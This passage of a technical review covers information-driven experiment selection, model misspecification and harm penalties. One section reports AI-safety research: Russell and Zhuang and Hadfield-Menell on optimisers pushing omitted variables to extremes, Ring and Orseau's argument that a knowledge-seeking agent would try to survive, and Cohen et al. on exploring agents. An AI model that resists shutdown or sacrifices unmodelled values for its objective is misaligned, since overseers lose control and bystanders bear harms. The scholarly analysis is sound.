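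Spreading the runs out doesn't always help. Burmaster simulated 30-run experiments that fitted a straight line to a quadratic response, and compared the joint error in the line's two coefficients. With a curvature of about $0.9\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, the error was about 40% larger for Huber's design than for a design with all the runs at the two ends. At $1.7\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, the error was 9% larger for the two-end design. A compromise, with a cluster of different settings near each end, had an error at most 1% larger than either design's, although Burmaster had used the true curvature to tune the width of the clusters.

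### Choosing by information when the model is wrong

Expected information gain has the same weakness. MacKay (1992) set out three information criteria in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* and warned that all of them assume the hypothesis space (the set of models under consideration) is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness". Rainforth and colleagues explain that this assumption matters more here than in ordinary data analysis because the selector uses the model to choose the data as well as to interpret them, and occasionally gets stuck repeating similar experiments.

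Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested whether choosing the most informative settings makes model error worse. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 runs each. The true response was quadratic, and settings ranged from 0 to 100. When the fitted model was quadratic or cubic, choosing by information reduced prediction error faster than choosing at random, and both methods ended with the same error. When the fitted model was a straight line, choosing by information gave worse predictions than choosing at random.

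The disadvantage was larger when the response was further from a line. A selector for a linear model chooses the same settings whatever the results, so the experiments were the same, but the larger misfit made their unrepresentative data more misleading. Sloman and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in simulated choices between gambles, where the simulated people followed a different theory of decision-making from the one the model assumed.

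Choosing experiments by information can still work well if only the noise model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* reports 10,000 simulated experiments in which the response was a straight line, but large errors were more common than the model assumed. The error in the estimated coefficients was 0.682 with random settings and 0.257 with the most informative ones. A reviewer therefore needs to know which part of the model is in doubt, because doubt about the shape of the curve is a much stronger argument against runs at the extremes than doubt about the noise.

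Several corrections reduce the damage, but few of them make the experiments milder. The simplest is to assume more noise. When Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000, the disadvantage of choosing experiments by information disappeared. Nearly all of the improvement remained when they kept the experiments' original settings, so it came from less confident predictions rather than better experiments. They acknowledge that assuming more noise also weakens the conclusions they can draw from the same data.

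Another approach is to give surprising data less weight. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, did this both when choosing experiments and when updating beliefs. They tested it with outliers and the wrong noise distribution, but not with the wrong curve. In a drug-concentration problem, it often gave the best predictions when the model was wrong, but did worse than the standard method when the model was right. In linear regression, most of the methods they compared still chose settings at the extremes.

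A correction for model error can even move an experiment to the boundary. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* scores each design by its information gain under the worst plausible departure from the model. In the straight-line test, this lowered the error only from 0.257 to 0.247. In a simulated trial that divided 100 people between two groups, the standard criterion put 41 in the first group, while the robust criterion put nobody there over a range of stronger settings. At one of these settings, the robust criterion had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.106 for the standard method. However, the criterion of Barlas and colleagues had an error of 0.076 with 39 people in the first group. Most of the benefit therefore came from the more cautious updating, and the extreme allocation added little.

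Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, address the choice of settings more directly. They split the prediction error into three parts, which the $x^2$ example illustrates. The first is the error of the best possible line, which is flat at a height of 1/3 and has a mean squared error of 0.089. No choice of settings can remove this error. The second is the 0.444 added when runs at ±1 put the line at 1 instead. The third depends on whether the first two errors reinforce or offset each other, and it is zero in this example but often not in nonlinear models.

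Their first correction gives a higher score to settings that resemble those where the experimenter needs predictions. When a linear model was fitted to a quadratic response, this worked better than plain information gain or random choice. Adding a reward for settings where the errors were likely to offset each other worked better still. The combined method also predicted best in locating sound sources and choosing blood-sampling times, even though its settings there resembled the target least of all the methods, so typical settings are not always the best protection against model error. The combined method does not work for every kind of error. It predicted much worse than the other methods on Barlas and colleagues' drug-concentration problem when there were outliers or incorrectly modelled noise.

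### When testing a model requires extreme settings

An experimenter who doubts a model can compare it with a rival and choose the experiment that best tells them apart. Under T-optimality, a common criterion for this, the experimenter chooses the settings where the two models disagree most after fitting the wrong one as well as possible. For a line and a quadratic, the T-optimal design is the most sensitive test for curvature described above, with a quarter of the runs at each end and half in the middle. Doubling the limits quadruples the disagreement, so this criterion also favours a wider region.

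Yuh and colleagues gave two explanations for a drug's effect on an enzyme. Let $K$ be the substrate concentration at which the enzyme reaches half its top speed without the drug. Suppose the amount of drug used would double this concentration under one explanation and halve the top speed under the other. At a substrate concentration of $K/10$, the predicted speeds differ by only 0.2% of the top speed without the drug. The difference is 8% at $K$, 38% at $10K$ and 49% at $100K$. Small concentrations are therefore nearly useless for distinguishing the explanations, but $10K$ already provides most of the available difference.

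Rival models can also disagree most at a moderate setting. After many runs at ±1, a flat line at 1 and the curve $x^2$ fit equally well, and the best place to compare them is 0. If the first runs had all been near 0, the best places to compare models would have been the two ends. A selector that compares models tends to choose settings where the existing data do least to distinguish them.

Some behaviour appears only at extreme settings. If a response is flat up to 0.8 and then rises steeply, no number of runs below 0.8 will show where the rise begins. Data from the extremes need not come from a new experiment. Records of accidental overdoses, for instance, may show what a very large dose does. In Box and Draper's example, the moderate design predicts better on average over the range than the design at ±1, but its predictions are worse at the limits. Its line predicts 0.33 at both ends, where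 the true value is 1, while the design at ±1 predicts 1 exactly.

### Forecasting harm outside the tested range

This weakness is serious when the model is used to forecast harm. Suppose the harm from a run is $x^2$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and someone has fitted a line to 100 runs at ±0.577. The line predicts a harm of 0.33 everywhere, which is correct at both tested settings. If the permitted region extends to ±3, a selector that maximises information about the line will choose one of those limits next. The true harm there is 9, but the line still predicts 0.33, with a standard error of 0.53.

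A veto on any experiment with a forecast harm above 2 would allow this run, even with a safety margin of three standard errors. The standard error accounts only for noise in the estimated line, not for possible curvature in the response. A Gaussian process would usually show more uncertainty this far from its data. The runs that made the forecast look reliable were all at ±0.577, and the selector chooses ±3 partly because it is so far from them. Before relying on such a forecast, a reviewer should find out the most extreme setting at which anyone has compared predicted harm with actual harm.

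## Listing the consequences that the criterion ignores

A veto needs a good forecast of harm, but even a perfect forecast won't change which experiment is selected unless there is a veto or a penalty that uses it. Expected information gain and the other criteria discussed so far don't take harm into account. Whoever runs the selector therefore has to work out separately what an experiment may do besides produce data.

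### Why harm cannot outweigh a small gain

The argument has three steps.

1. Expected information gain depends only on the predicted data, so two experiments with the same predicted data tie, whatever else they do.
2. A selector that takes the highest score has no basis for choosing between them. Some accident of the software, such as their order in a list, decides which one it runs.
3. If one of them scores even 0.01 bits more, the selector picks that one. Making its side effects worse changes neither score, so no amount of harm can reverse the choice.

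This holds for any criterion that scores only the data, as long as the selector always takes the highest score.

In the one-slope model with both variances equal to 1, a run at a setting of 10 gives 3.33 bits. A run at 10.07 gives 0.01 bits more, which narrows the remaining uncertainty about the slope by 0.7%. Suppose the vessel under test survives any setting up to 10.05 but bursts one second after a measurement at any higher setting. If the permitted region extends to 10.07, the selector will choose 10.07 and burst the vessel, even if ten people are standing next to it.

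Harm lowers the score only if it spoils the data. Suppose a run at 10 has a 50% chance of destroying the sensor before it gives a reading, whatever the slope is. This halves the expected gain from 3.33 bits to 1.665. A safe run at 3 gives 1.661 bits, so the selector still picks the run at 10.

Adding the harm to the model can make the selector more likely to cause it. If nobody knows whether a dose causes seizures, the model can include this as another unknown, with even odds. A run that settles the question then yields one bit of information, which counts in favour of choosing that dose.

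### When information and harm rise together

If a criterion ignores harm, and its score is unrelated to harm across the permitted experiments, the experiment it selects will on average be as harmful as one picked at random. But in many systems a larger disturbance produces both a clearer signal and more damage, so selecting for a clearer signal also selects for more damage.

If the scores and harms of the candidate experiments follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the expected harm of the top-scoring candidate is $\rho$ times its expected score. Both are measured in standard deviations above the average candidate.

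| Correlation between score and harm | Harm of the choice, 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

Even a weak correlation between score and harm has a noticeable effect when the list is long. A reviewer can estimate the correlation by asking someone to rate the harm of a random sample of candidates without seeing their scores. Rating the top scorers too is useful, since the relationship may be different among them.

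The correlation can also be negative. For example, a reactor may overheat if it gets too little coolant. The coolant flow can be anything from 0 to 10, the reactor's temperature without coolant is known, and the experimenter wants to know how much each unit of flow lowers the temperature. This is the one-slope model again, so the most informative setting is a flow of 10, which is also the safest. The selector picks it because it is the most informative, which is also why it picked the setting that burst the vessel.

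Suppose the temperature without coolant is also unknown, so the model has an intercept as well as a slope. The D-optimal design then keeps half the runs at a flow of 10, the safest setting, and moves the other half to a flow of 0, the most dangerous.

### A checklist of side effects

Finding out whether harm and information rise together first requires a list of the possible harms. A practical way to start the list is to ask which parts of the world the instruments cover, when the recording ends, and whose experience it leaves out. The table gives one invented example of each of four kinds of side effect.

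| What the experiment may affect | Example | What the data cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | A trial gives patients a high dose of a drug | Drug levels in the blood for eight hours | Kidney damage that appears a week later |
| Things outside the measured system | A chemical plant tries a higher reactor temperature | The yield of the reactor | Fish that die in the warmer waste water downstream |
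| Lasting or irreversible change | An ecologist adds a predator to a lake to learn which species eat which | Fish counts for one season | The predator's descendants, which are still there ten years later |
| People who did not consent | A city's software lengthens red lights to learn how drivers change their routes | Traffic on the main roads | Delayed ambulances and extra traffic on residential streets |

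For the subject, the main comparison is between when the recording ends and when harm could appear. Taking the measurements can itself cause harm, which is why the paediatric heart-failure trial limited blood sampling.

Checking the model does not protect things outside the measured system. The plant's model could predict the reactor's yield perfectly and pass every lack-of-fit test without including any variable for the river. A reviewer who has just confirmed that a model is accurate may easily forget this.

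It helps to look for a milder experiment that produces the same data. In the lake example, the ecologist could put the predator in a netted enclosure and remove it at the end of the season, and the counts inside might be nearly as informative. When two experiments are equally informative, choosing the one with the smaller aftermath loses no information. The selector doesn't account for aftermath, and the enclosure may not even be on its list, so a person has to look for the milder option.

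Whether people consented matters as well as how much harm they face. A patient may knowingly accept a serious risk in a trial, while a driver held up by a traffic experiment has had no chance to refuse even a short delay. The delayed drivers may not appear in the data, so a reviewer who looks only at the participants will miss them.

A checklist like this covers only the harms somebody thinks of. That would be especially worrying if optimisation tended to push whatever was missing from the list to an extreme, as some researchers have argued.

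### Whether omitted variables go to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered systems whose objective depends on only some of the variables they control. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, including Russell, (2024) give a related warning about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. They write in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that if the reward differs even rarely from what the designers really value, the outcome can be very bad.

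The words "often" and "can" are needed. Suppose a program chooses $x$ and $z$, each between 0 and 10, to maximise $-(x-3)^2$. It sets $x$ to 3, but every value of $z$ gives the same score, so the objective neither favours nor penalises extreme values of $z$. Optimisation pushes $z$ to an extreme only if changing $z$ makes it possible to improve the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result for a world with four features:

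- People value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is fully used, more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The objective covers only some of the attributes, and increases whenever one of them does.

If the optimiser reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective. This would increase the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

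Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

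The final state isn't always worse than the starting point. If all four attributes had started at 1, for a total of 4, ending at 14.1 would have been an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions that guarantee a loss. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough.

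An information criterion sometimes meets the assumptions of the first theorem. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 100 units. Each run at a setting of 1 costs one unit, and full protective shielding for the staff costs 20. The laboratory can afford 80 runs with the shielding, which give 3.17 bits of information about the slope, or 100 runs without it, which give 3.33 bits. Software that divides the budget to maximise information will drop the shielding for an extra 0.16 bits. Recovery time between doses may be cut for the same reason if the schedule has a fixed length, because a shorter recovery leaves room for more doses.

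Other experiments don't meet the theorem's assumptions. In the cooled reactor with one unknown, safety and information rise together, so the selector doesn't have to trade one for the other. For a fading signal, the score rises and then falls over time, but the theorem applies only to objectives that always increase.

A limit on the setting can also stop the selector from sacrificing more health for information. Suppose a patient's health can be at most 10 minus the dose, and a higher dose always gives more information. With no other limit, the selector chooses a dose of 10, which leaves the patient with no health. If the dose can't exceed 4, health can still be as high as 6, and reducing it further wouldn't provide any more information.

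The general claim that omitted variables go to extremes is therefore too strong for experiment selectors. A better rule for a reviewer is to look for anything missing from the score that depends on the same scarce resource as data collection, such as money, time or the subject's health.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider how to handle the missing attributes. If the optimiser can hold all of them constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain, though they admit that this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. If the list has to be short, they show that it should contain the attributes people currently value most per unit of resource. Small steps that improve the score then make people better off overall, as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources and people revise the list as the world changes. This supports starting the checklist with the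 most serious harms, but it gives little assurance about an experiment selector, which may go from the mildest setting to the most severe in a single step.

### Planning several tests ahead

A selector that scores one run at a time also ignores how that run affects later ones. A planner that scores a whole series of runs accounts for those effects. It has some reason to avoid damage, even though its criterion measures only information, because a broken system yields no more data.

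Knowledge-seeking agents are idealised programs whose only goal is to learn about their environment. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. It chooses each action for the information it expects from the whole series, including what that action might make it possible to learn later. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined the standard version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent can start with a prior over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take.

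Their agent doesn't count noise as information, unlike an earlier one that Orseau said might stare at a detuned television forever (Muehlhauser 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter 2015) calls the earlier kind entropy-seeking and the later kind information-seeking. An entropy-seeking agent values any observation it can't predict, including noise, while an information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain, which is zero for pure noise.

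The 2013 agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau describes a trap in which every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that only aimed to predict its future correctly might jump in, since its predictions there would be perfect. But there is nothing to learn in the trap, so a knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to jumping in. (It can only avoid a trap that it has some reason to expect.)

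In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered environments that can rewrite the agent's own code. They argued, without a full proof, that a knowledge-seeking agent would try to survive in order to keep learning, and that the threat of death would make it "somewhat more timorous". They also thought this agent would be the only one of their four main agents that didn't consistently falsify its own observations.

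This caution protects only what the agent needs for further observations, and it ends with the last observation that counts. Leike and Hutter's agents have a finite lifetime and maximise the information they receive up to its final step. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent with a finite horizon gives no weight to what happens afterwards.

Suppose a planner has ten tests left on a single pressure vessel. The response follows the one-slope model, with both variances equal to 1. A mild test at a setting of 1 does no damage. A severe test at 10 gives a reading and then bursts the vessel, which rules out further tests. The total information depends on the sum of the squared settings, so the plans are easy to compare.

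| Plan | Total information (bits) | What happens to the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mild tests | 1.73 | It survives |
| The severe test first | 3.33 | It bursts after the first test |
| Four mild tests, then the severe one | 3.36 | It bursts after the fifth test |
| Nine mild tests, then the severe one | 3.39 | It bursts after the tenth test |

A one-step selector bursts the vessel immediately, because the severe test gives 3.33 bits and a mild one only 0.5. The planner saves the severe test for last. Anyone watching the first nine tests would think the procedure looks careful, and might trust it with something more valuable. But the planner keeps the vessel intact only because an intact vessel can still provide data. If someone approves an eleventh test, the planner bursts the vessel on that one instead of the tenth. The plan doesn't depend on the vessel's price or on whether anyone needs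 it after the tests.

The planner also has little reason to wait, since bursting the vessel last instead of first gains only 0.06 bits. Suppose a new vessel could give a reading at 10.5 before bursting, but one worn by mild tests could only reach 10. Testing the new vessel at 10.5 straight away would give 3.40 bits, slightly more than nine mild tests followed by a test at 10, so the planner would burst it first.

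When damage is possible but not certain, the planner takes more risk as the end approaches. Suppose there are ten tests, each answering a separate question. The mild version of a test gives 1 bit, while the strong version gives 1.5 bits but has a 10% chance of destroying the system after the measurement. Using the strong version reduces the information expected from the remaining tests by a tenth, so it is worthwhile only when those tests would otherwise give less than 5 bits. The best plan uses the mild version for the first six tests and the strong version for the last four. It gives 11.2 bits on average, with a 34% chance of destroying the system. A one-step selector uses the strong version every time and gets only 9.8 bits on average, with a 65% chance of destroying the system. Planning ahead roughly halves the risk in this example, but concentrates all of it in the last four tests.

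A planner's behaviour also depends on whether the last test has a fixed date. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent always values what it will know a fixed number of steps ahead, so its horizon keeps moving. A planner that always looks ten tests ahead would plan nine mild tests and a burst, but after the first mild test it would make a new plan with the burst again ten tests away, so it would never burst the vessel. The same planner with a fixed end date would burst it on the last day, so a reviewer should ask which kind of horizon a planner has.

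### Exploring without end

The planner in these examples knows which tests are dangerous. In practice, an agent may have to find out by trying them. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can get from any situation to any other. In such an environment, the agent can recover from every mistake.

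Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. They study agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. This standard is fairly weak because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows. Their theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to keep rewards close to the maximum forever.

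Under these assumptions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second case incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. (For agents that approach the best achievable reward only on average over time, the conclusion is slightly weaker.)

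The proof relies on the fact that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose an agent has tried some plan 1,000 times with poor results and never tries it again. Another computable environment could have produced the same history but give the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st try. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, and in the second it would never get that reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat every computable plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero with further tries.

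The agents this applies to include two that explore by seeking information, BayesExp and Inq. BayesExp explores whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold that shrinks over time, while Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain. When they explore, both act like knowledge-seeking agents. Cohen and colleagues show that both try everything even if the environment offers maximum rewards forever, so they too end up destroyed or incapacitated.

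The danger comes from requiring eventual success in every possible environment, and an agent without that requirement may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. Trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has a value below 0.46, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops trying. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the danger of exploring forever.

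The theorem doesn't apply directly to a one-step experiment selector, which makes a limited number of runs, earns no reward, and doesn't have to succeed in every computable environment. Its model is usually a narrow family, such as all straight lines, in which the response to a setting doesn't change on the 1,001st run. The selector therefore doesn't need to try every action, and a D-optimal selector for a line uses the same two settings however long it runs. The permitted region also rules out many actions from the start. The selector can still do its worst damage on the first run, so these differences don't make it safe.

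A selector would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions if it ran indefinitely and kept adding new explanations to its model, since each new explanation may be a reason to try something again. Yuh and colleagues' system adds explanations in a limited way, by having a language model propose equations. Even without the theorem, small risks accumulate. If each run has an independent 1% chance of causing lasting damage, 100 runs have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

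Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more information Mentee expects from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Expected information gain therefore affects only when exploration happens, and a human mentor can consider side effects when choosing what to try. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, who doesn't have to be an expert. Its safety depends on the mentor not exploring recklessly.

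## Adding known harms and costs to the choice

Once someone has listed an experiment's side effects and estimated how bad they are, those estimates still have to affect which experiment the selector picks. There are three common ways to arrange this:

- Limit the region. The selector maximises information, but the permitted region leaves out settings that do too much harm.
- Subtract a penalty. The selector maximises information minus a price for harm.
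- Require a certain amount of information. The selector looks for the least harmful experiment that yields it.

All three methods can lead to the same experiment. In the one-slope model with both variances equal to 1, suppose the harm of a run is the square of its setting. A limit of 3 on the setting, a penalty of 0.05 nats per unit of harm and a requirement of 1.15 nats (1.66 bits) of information all produce a run at 3. The table shows how the methods differ when the measurements are noisier but the limit, penalty and requirement stay the same.

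| Noise variance | Setting under the limit | Setting under the penalty | Setting under the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.45 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 10.4 |

With more noise, each unit of harm yields less information, so the penalised run gets milder and eventually isn't worth doing. The requirement has the opposite effect, because a noisier experiment needs a stronger intervention to provide the same information. Anyone who uses a requirement should therefore combine it with a limit.

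### Hard limits and the margin they need

If information keeps rising with the setting, the selector will choose the highest setting allowed. In *LORDs*, Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong (2025) computed D-optimal designs for cancer trials that record both whether a drug works and whether it is toxic. They capped the dose at the maximum tolerated dose, defined as the dose at which 20% of patients have a toxic reaction. In their four invented scenarios, the designs assigned between 25% and 50% of patients to the highest dose allowed. In one scenario, the cap was 80 mg and 36% of patients got that dose.

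The best design also depends on what the experiment is meant to estimate. In the same scenario, the best design for estimating the dose most likely to work without toxicity used about 47 mg as its higher dose and gave nobody 80 mg.

In another scenario, doses were capped at 320 mg, at which only 0.4% of patients would have a toxic reaction. Raising the cap to about 1,000 mg, at which 23% would, made the design about 5.4 times as efficient, so 100 patients would provide as much information as 536 under the lower cap. By the trial's assumed toxicity curve, about seven of those 100 patients would have toxic reactions, compared with about one of the 536. But both designs give a quarter of the patients 7.5 mg, far below the smallest effective dose of 80 mg. That is 134 people under the lower cap and 25 under the higher one. Which cap is better for patients depends on how bad it is to go without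 effective treatment compared with having a toxic reaction.

Sverdlov and colleagues also tried a lower limit, which excluded doses too weak to work. Across the four scenarios, the limit reduced the efficiency of the D-optimal design to between 57% and 90%, so a trial would need 11% to 75% more patients.

Because the selector works at the limit, small errors in carrying out the experiment matter a great deal. Suppose a vessel becomes dangerous above a pressure of 10, and the actual pressure varies around the chosen one with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the limit is 10, about half the runs will exceed it. If the limit is 9.4, about one run in 740 will go above 10. In the one-slope model, this margin costs 0.09 bits on a single run, or about 13% more runs for the same precision. (A margin of this kind covers only variation in the equipment, not doubt about where the danger begins.)

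### Setting the price of harm

With a penalty, the selector maximises

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+x^2) - \lambda x^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of harm in nats. The derivative is $x/(1+x^2) - 2\lambda x$, which is zero when $1 + x^2 = 1/(2\lambda)$. The best setting is therefore

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\lambda} - 1}$$

if $\lambda$ is below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, even the smallest run does more harm than its information is worth, and the best setting is 0.

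| Price $\lambda$ | Best setting | Information (bits) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.95 | 3.32 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 4.90 | 2.32 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.66 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weight on harm from 0.005 to 0.05 removes 91% of the harm and half of the information. Pronzato (2010) showed in *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding* that this shift towards safer settings is fairly general. For suitable cost functions, a high enough weight makes the design points gather around the lowest-cost settings.

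A penalty also gives the selector a stopping rule. After a run at 3, the variance of the slope is 0.1, and with the penalty set at 0.05, no further run is worth its harm. Under a limit alone, the selector would keep making runs at 3 indefinitely. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) describes a planner that decides after each result whether to continue. Its reward is the total information gained minus the total cost of the experiments.

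The form of the penalty matters as much as its weight. Suppose the harm is proportional to the setting $x$, so the penalty is $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the best setting is almost 20. As $\lambda$ rises, the best setting falls to about 2, then drops straight to 0 when $\lambda$ passes 0.40. A setting between 0 and 2 is never best, because a very low setting yields almost no information but still does some harm.

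Changing the units of information can also change the chosen setting by accident. If someone switches the software from nats to bits and leaves $\lambda$ at 0.05, the information term grows by 44% but the penalty stays the same, so the chosen setting moves from 3 to about 3.7.

Nothing in the model determines $\lambda$. Two people can agree about how the system works and how much harm each setting does, and still disagree about how much harm to accept for a nat of information. The literature mostly leaves $\lambda$ to whoever designs the experiment. Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006), in *Least costly identification experiment for control*, describe the weights in their own cost function as "arbitrarily chosen". *Penalized locally optimal experimental designs for nonlinear models* (2008) has the researcher define a function expressing which features of a design are desirable. Leaving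 the choice to the researcher seems fine when the experiment spends the researcher's own time or money, but it is harder to defend when the researcher gets the information and other people bear the harm.

Few patients or residents could say what $\lambda$ should be, but many could choose between the rows of a table like the one above if it described the harm in ordinary terms. *Optimal Exact Designs of Multiresponse Experiments under Linear and Sparsity Constraints* (2025) similarly recommends offering more than one design to choose from, and works out designs for six versions of a 100-patient trial under different constraints.

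A reviewer can also work backwards from a choice already made to the weight it gives to harm. In this model, choosing a run at $x$ implies a weight of $1/(2(1+x^2))$. If a laboratory approves a run at 3 for one test and a run at 9.95 for another, with the same kind of harm, it has given that harm one tenth of the weight in the second test. There may be a good reason for the difference, but someone at the laboratory should be able to explain it.

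### When one severe run does less harm than many mild ones

One run at 10 is as informative about the slope as 100 runs at 1, but the total harm can differ greatly, depending on how harm grows with the setting.

| Harm of a run at $x$ | One run at 10 | 100 runs at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 100 |
| $x^2$ | 100 | 100 |
| $x^4$ | 10,000 | 100 |

More generally, if a run of size $x$ does harm $x^p$ and the experimenter needs $nx^2$ to equal a fixed total $B$, the total harm is $Bx^{p-2}$. This total falls as $x$ increases if $p < 2$ and rises if $p > 2$.

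Many experiments also do a fixed amount of harm in every run, such as the anaesthetic and biopsy that each animal in a study might need. Suppose this adds 16 units to a harm of $x^4$ per run. A hundred runs at size 1 then do 1,700 units of harm, a single run at size 10 does 10,016, and 25 runs at size 2 do 800, which is the minimum. With a fixed harm of $c$ per run, the best size is $c^{1/4}$, so a more harmful biopsy favours fewer animals and larger doses.

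Total harm doesn't show how the harm is distributed among people. If harm is proportional to the dose, the single severe run does less harm in total, but one person bears all of it. An ethics committee might reasonably prefer a hundred people with a mild headache to one with a seizure, even if the seizure is scored as less total harm. A limit on the harm to any one person protects against this. A limit on total harm doesn't, because if harm grows with the square of the dose, a limit of 100 units allows either 100 runs at dose 1 or a single run at dose 10.

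### Dividing information by cost

Many selectors divide an experiment's expected benefit by its cost instead of subtracting the cost. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) divides the expected improvement from a trial by its cost. The search therefore tends to try low-cost changes, such as adjusting a parameter, before rebuilding a device, unless the expected improvement from rebuilding is much larger. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) divides information by cost to score experiments proposed by AI research agents, and gives any experiment over the budget a score of zero. The cost covers setup, interventions and repeated runs.

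Dividing by harm avoids having to choose $\lambda$, but the selector's choice then doesn't depend on the overall level of harm. If every experiment on the list became 1,000 times as harmful, all the ratios would shrink by the same factor and the selector would make the same choice. Subtracting a penalty with a fixed $\lambda$ would probably rule out every experiment in that case. A selector that uses a ratio therefore needs a separate rule for when to do nothing.

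The ratio also depends on fixed costs. In the one-slope model, suppose each run costs $x^2 + c$. The setting with the most information per unit of cost is 1.3 if $c$ is 1, 2.7 if $c$ is 10, and 6.1 if $c$ is 100. If $c$ is zero, the ratio is highest for vanishingly small runs. Adding a large administrative cost to every run will therefore make the selector choose stronger interventions, even though they are no safer than before.

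*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) combines several of these controls. In its simulated tests, a measurement costs more near the centre of a hazard zone, and the total cost must stay within a budget that allows about ten measurements. Each setting must also lie within a fixed distance of the previous one. This last rule seems especially useful for a selector that might otherwise jump from the mildest setting to the most severe, because people can see the results of intermediate settings first. It only helps if someone looks at those results or the selector's model includes the harm.

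### Choosing doses for patients

The first trial of a cancer drug in patients usually aims to find the maximum tolerated dose, defined here as the dose at which one patient in three has a serious toxic reaction. Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger (2003), in *Bayesian Optimal Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*, added a limit to information-optimal designs for such trials. Each new patient gets the most informative dose among those whose estimated probability of being too high is below a chosen level.

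Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, tested a version of this with a 5% level in 2,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each. The table gives the average number of patients per trial who got more than the maximum tolerated dose, the number who had toxic reactions, and the error of the final estimate.

| How the trial chooses each dose | Patients overdosed | Toxic reactions | Error |
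|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal, with the 5% limit | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.143 |
| Most informative about the slope, no limit | 3.0 | 5.6 | 0.126 |
| Dose with a 25% chance of being too high | 4.7 | 6.3 | 0.138 |
| Balances current patients, later patients and the final estimate | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.126 |
| Current best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose | 15.0 | 8.7 | 0.118 |

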